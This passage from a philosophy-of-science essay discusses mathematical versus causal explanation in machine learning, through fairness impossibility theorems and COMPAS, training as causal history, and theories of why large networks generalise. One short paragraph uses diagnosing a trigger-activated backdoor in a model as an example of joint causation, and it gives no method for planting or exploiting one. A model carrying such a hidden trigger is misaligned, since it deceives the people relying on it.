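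- **Calibration within groups.** In each group, the score matches the facts. For example, 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 have the disease.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People without the disease have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People with the disease have the same average score in both groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the disease is equally common in both groups. A small example shows why. Suppose each group has 100 people, with 50 true cases in group A and 20 in group B. Let s be the average score of people with the disease and t the average score of people without it, the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to its number of true cases, so

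50s + 50t = 50 for group A, and

20s + 80t = 20 for group B.

The only solution is s = 1 and t = 0, so everyone with the disease scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a similar result for tests that answer only yes or no. Let p be the proportion of a group that has the disease, PPV the proportion of positive results that are right, FNR the proportion of true cases that the test misses, and FPR the proportion of healthy people who get a positive result. Then

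FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a test finds 80% of the true cases in both groups, and 80% of its positive results are right in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 50 | 20 |
| True cases found | 40 | 16 |
| All positive results | 50 | 20 |
| False positives | 10 | 4 |
| Healthy people | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A healthy person in group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm. No change to the weights, the architecture or the chip could equalise the two rates without changing the other figures. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their own theorem holds however the scores are computed, so it also applies to human judges. If a neural network and a panel of doctors both show the pattern, tracing the causes of each decision would not explain why they share it.

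Buijsman cites the theorem as an example of explanation by constraint. He misstates its conditions, though the mistake doesn't affect his philosophical point. In place of calibration, he requires both groups to have the same probability of a positive result. A perfect test fails that requirement, because it gives positive results to 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions allow perfect prediction.

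Mathematics explains less when the question is broader. The COMPAS tool estimates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. COMPAS's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that these findings are connected because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the data. Given that difference, a tool whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both groups must have unequal error rates of some kind.

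But the formula alone doesn't give the size of the gap. If COMPAS had missed the same proportion of reoffenders in both groups, the false positive rate for black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The gap was wider because COMPAS missed a smaller proportion of black reoffenders. Explaining that difference in misses requires facts about the tool and the people it rated, and explaining why the reoffending rates differed requires facts about society. Lange divides the cicada case similarly. Mathematics explains why prime life cycles coincide less often with those of predators, but the explanation of why cicadas *have* prime life cycles is causal, because it involves natural selection.

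Craver and Povich's objection also applies here. From the unequal false positive rates and the other figures in the table, we can deduce that the disease is more common in group A. But the test's errors don't explain why more people in group A are ill, because people have the disease before anyone tests them and the test doesn't cause it. The theorem can explain a pattern in the errors without any causal account of the network, but we still need causal knowledge about patients to tell that the difference in disease rates helps explain the errors, and not the reverse.

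### Training as a causal history

The question of why training produced a particular network has a causal answer in the ordinary sense. A machine reads examples, repeatedly changes numbers in its memory, and produces a file that would have been different if the examples had been different. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare this to mechanics in physics, with gradients pushing a network's weights through the space of possible weights as forces move an object through physical space. They list four things that shape this movement: the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule. Researchers can inspect all four and record every weight and gradient during training. The authors see complexity, rather than lack of access, as the obstacle to a theory.

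Even the simplest training run raises both causal and mathematical questions. A network with a single weight, y = wx, might be trained on one example that pairs the input 1 with the output 2. The squared error is (w − 2)², and its slope is 2(w − 2). Gradient descent subtracts a fraction of the slope from w at each step. If the fraction is 0.25 and w starts at 0, w becomes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. If the example had paired 1 with 3, w would have approached 3, so the example is a cause of the final weight. But the explanation for why w approaches 2 from any starting point is mathematical, because it rests on the fact that each step halves the distance to 2.

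Buijsman would say that even the dependence on the example holds between abstract objects. This may be true of the relation between a data set and a function, but it doesn't explain why a hospital has one file of weights and not another. That depends on what some machine did with some data.

Woodward's interventionist theory fits training better than Salmon's and Dowe's theories, which require a physical process linking cause to effect. Face recognition systems did badly on darker skin because photographs of darker-skinned people were missing from their training data, and no physical process leads from missing photographs to an error. Lange notes that explanations citing absences are usually still causal, because they describe how causes are arranged in the world. Interventionists can count the absence as a cause because adding the missing photographs reduced the errors.

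Training examples may also have an effect only in combination. Suppose engineers want to know why a model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. They retrain the model without one batch of examples, and the backdoor disappears. It also disappears when they put that batch back and leave out another.

Each batch is a cause of this backdoor by Woodward's standard, given that the other is present. It therefore makes no sense to ask how much of the backdoor came from each batch, just as it makes no sense to ask how much of a fire came from the match and how much from the oxygen. Engineers who tested each batch by training the model on it alone would miss both causes.

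### Why large networks generalise

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit the examples perfectly in many ways, some of which give poor answers for new inputs. Suppose the examples pair 0 with 0, 1 with 1 and 2 with 2. Both y = x and y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) fit them exactly, but for the input 3 the first gives 3 and the second gives 9. Fitting the examples closely but doing poorly on new inputs is called overfitting. Classical learning theory gives conditions under which a model will avoid overfitting, but large networks often do well on new inputs without meeting them.

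Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, proposed an influential explanation based on the information bottleneck. They used mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. A layer T should reveal a lot about the correct answer Y but no more than necessary about the input X. The best trade-off minimises

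I(X; T) − β I(T; Y),

where I stands for mutual information and β sets how much the answer matters compared with compression.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks with 12 inputs, each 0 or 1. They measured how much information each layer held about the input and the answer by sorting each neuron's activations into 30 bins between −1 and 1. The layers first gained information about the answer, then lost information about the input over a much longer phase. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent and believed it was "largely responsible" for the absence of overfitting.

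Buijsman offers this as another explanation by constraint, because the trade-off applies to any learning method. He adds that the explanation is also counterfactual, because without the compression phase the networks would have overfitted much more. The two claims are separate, since the mathematical trade-off limits what any network can achieve but doesn't imply that training will bring a network close to the limit. The claim that training does so is causal, and experiments can test it.

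In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the original result and then changed one factor at a time. The original networks used tanh, a function whose output levels off near −1 and 1. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression phase disappeared, but when they removed the randomness from training by using all the examples at every step, the tanh networks still compressed. They also found that some networks generalised without compressing and others compressed without generalising.

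Much of the apparent compression came from sorting activations into bins to measure it. As the weights of a tanh network grow, most activations move close to −1 or 1. Activations of 0.95 and 0.99 then fall into the same bin and are counted as equal, although they are still different values in the network. A neuron whose activations all fall into the two outermost bins seems to carry only about one bit. Saxe and colleagues found that networks do discard information about irrelevant parts of the input, but while learning the task and not in a later phase.

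Later studies gave mixed results. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review, describes one study in which networks with more compression in the final layer generalised better, and another in which deep linear networks generalised without compression. The theory as a general explanation is now mainly of historical interest, though the mathematics of the trade-off is still valid.

The question remains open in 2026. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) finds that current proposals all appeal to a preference for simpler models among the many that fit the data. In the example above, such a preference would select y = x. Classical theory includes a proof linking the simplicity of a whole *class* of models to good performance on new inputs, but nobody has a matching proof for individual models. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reports rigorous results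 for relatively simple cases, such as linear regression with more adjustable numbers than examples. Simon and colleagues expect a general theory but say that no unified framework yet explains why networks perform so well.

Researchers also disagree about whether networks find simple solutions because of gradient descent. *Deep lifts* (2026) belongs to a line of work on networks that generalise even with very crude training methods. One idea in this area is that most settings of the weights that fit the data give simple functions, so almost any method of finding such weights would work. That would seem to be a mathematical explanation, since it depends on counting possibilities and not on the details of training.

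Lange discusses a similar case from the philosopher Peter Lipton. If someone throws a bunch of sticks into the air, more of them will be near the horizontal than near the vertical at any moment, because there are more ways for a stick to be horizontal. Lange hesitates to call this explanation purely mathematical, because it works only if the throw is about equally likely to leave a stick pointing in any direction, which is a fact about causes. Likewise, even if most of the weights that fit the data generalise well, we would still need to know that training doesn't favour the ones that generalise badly.
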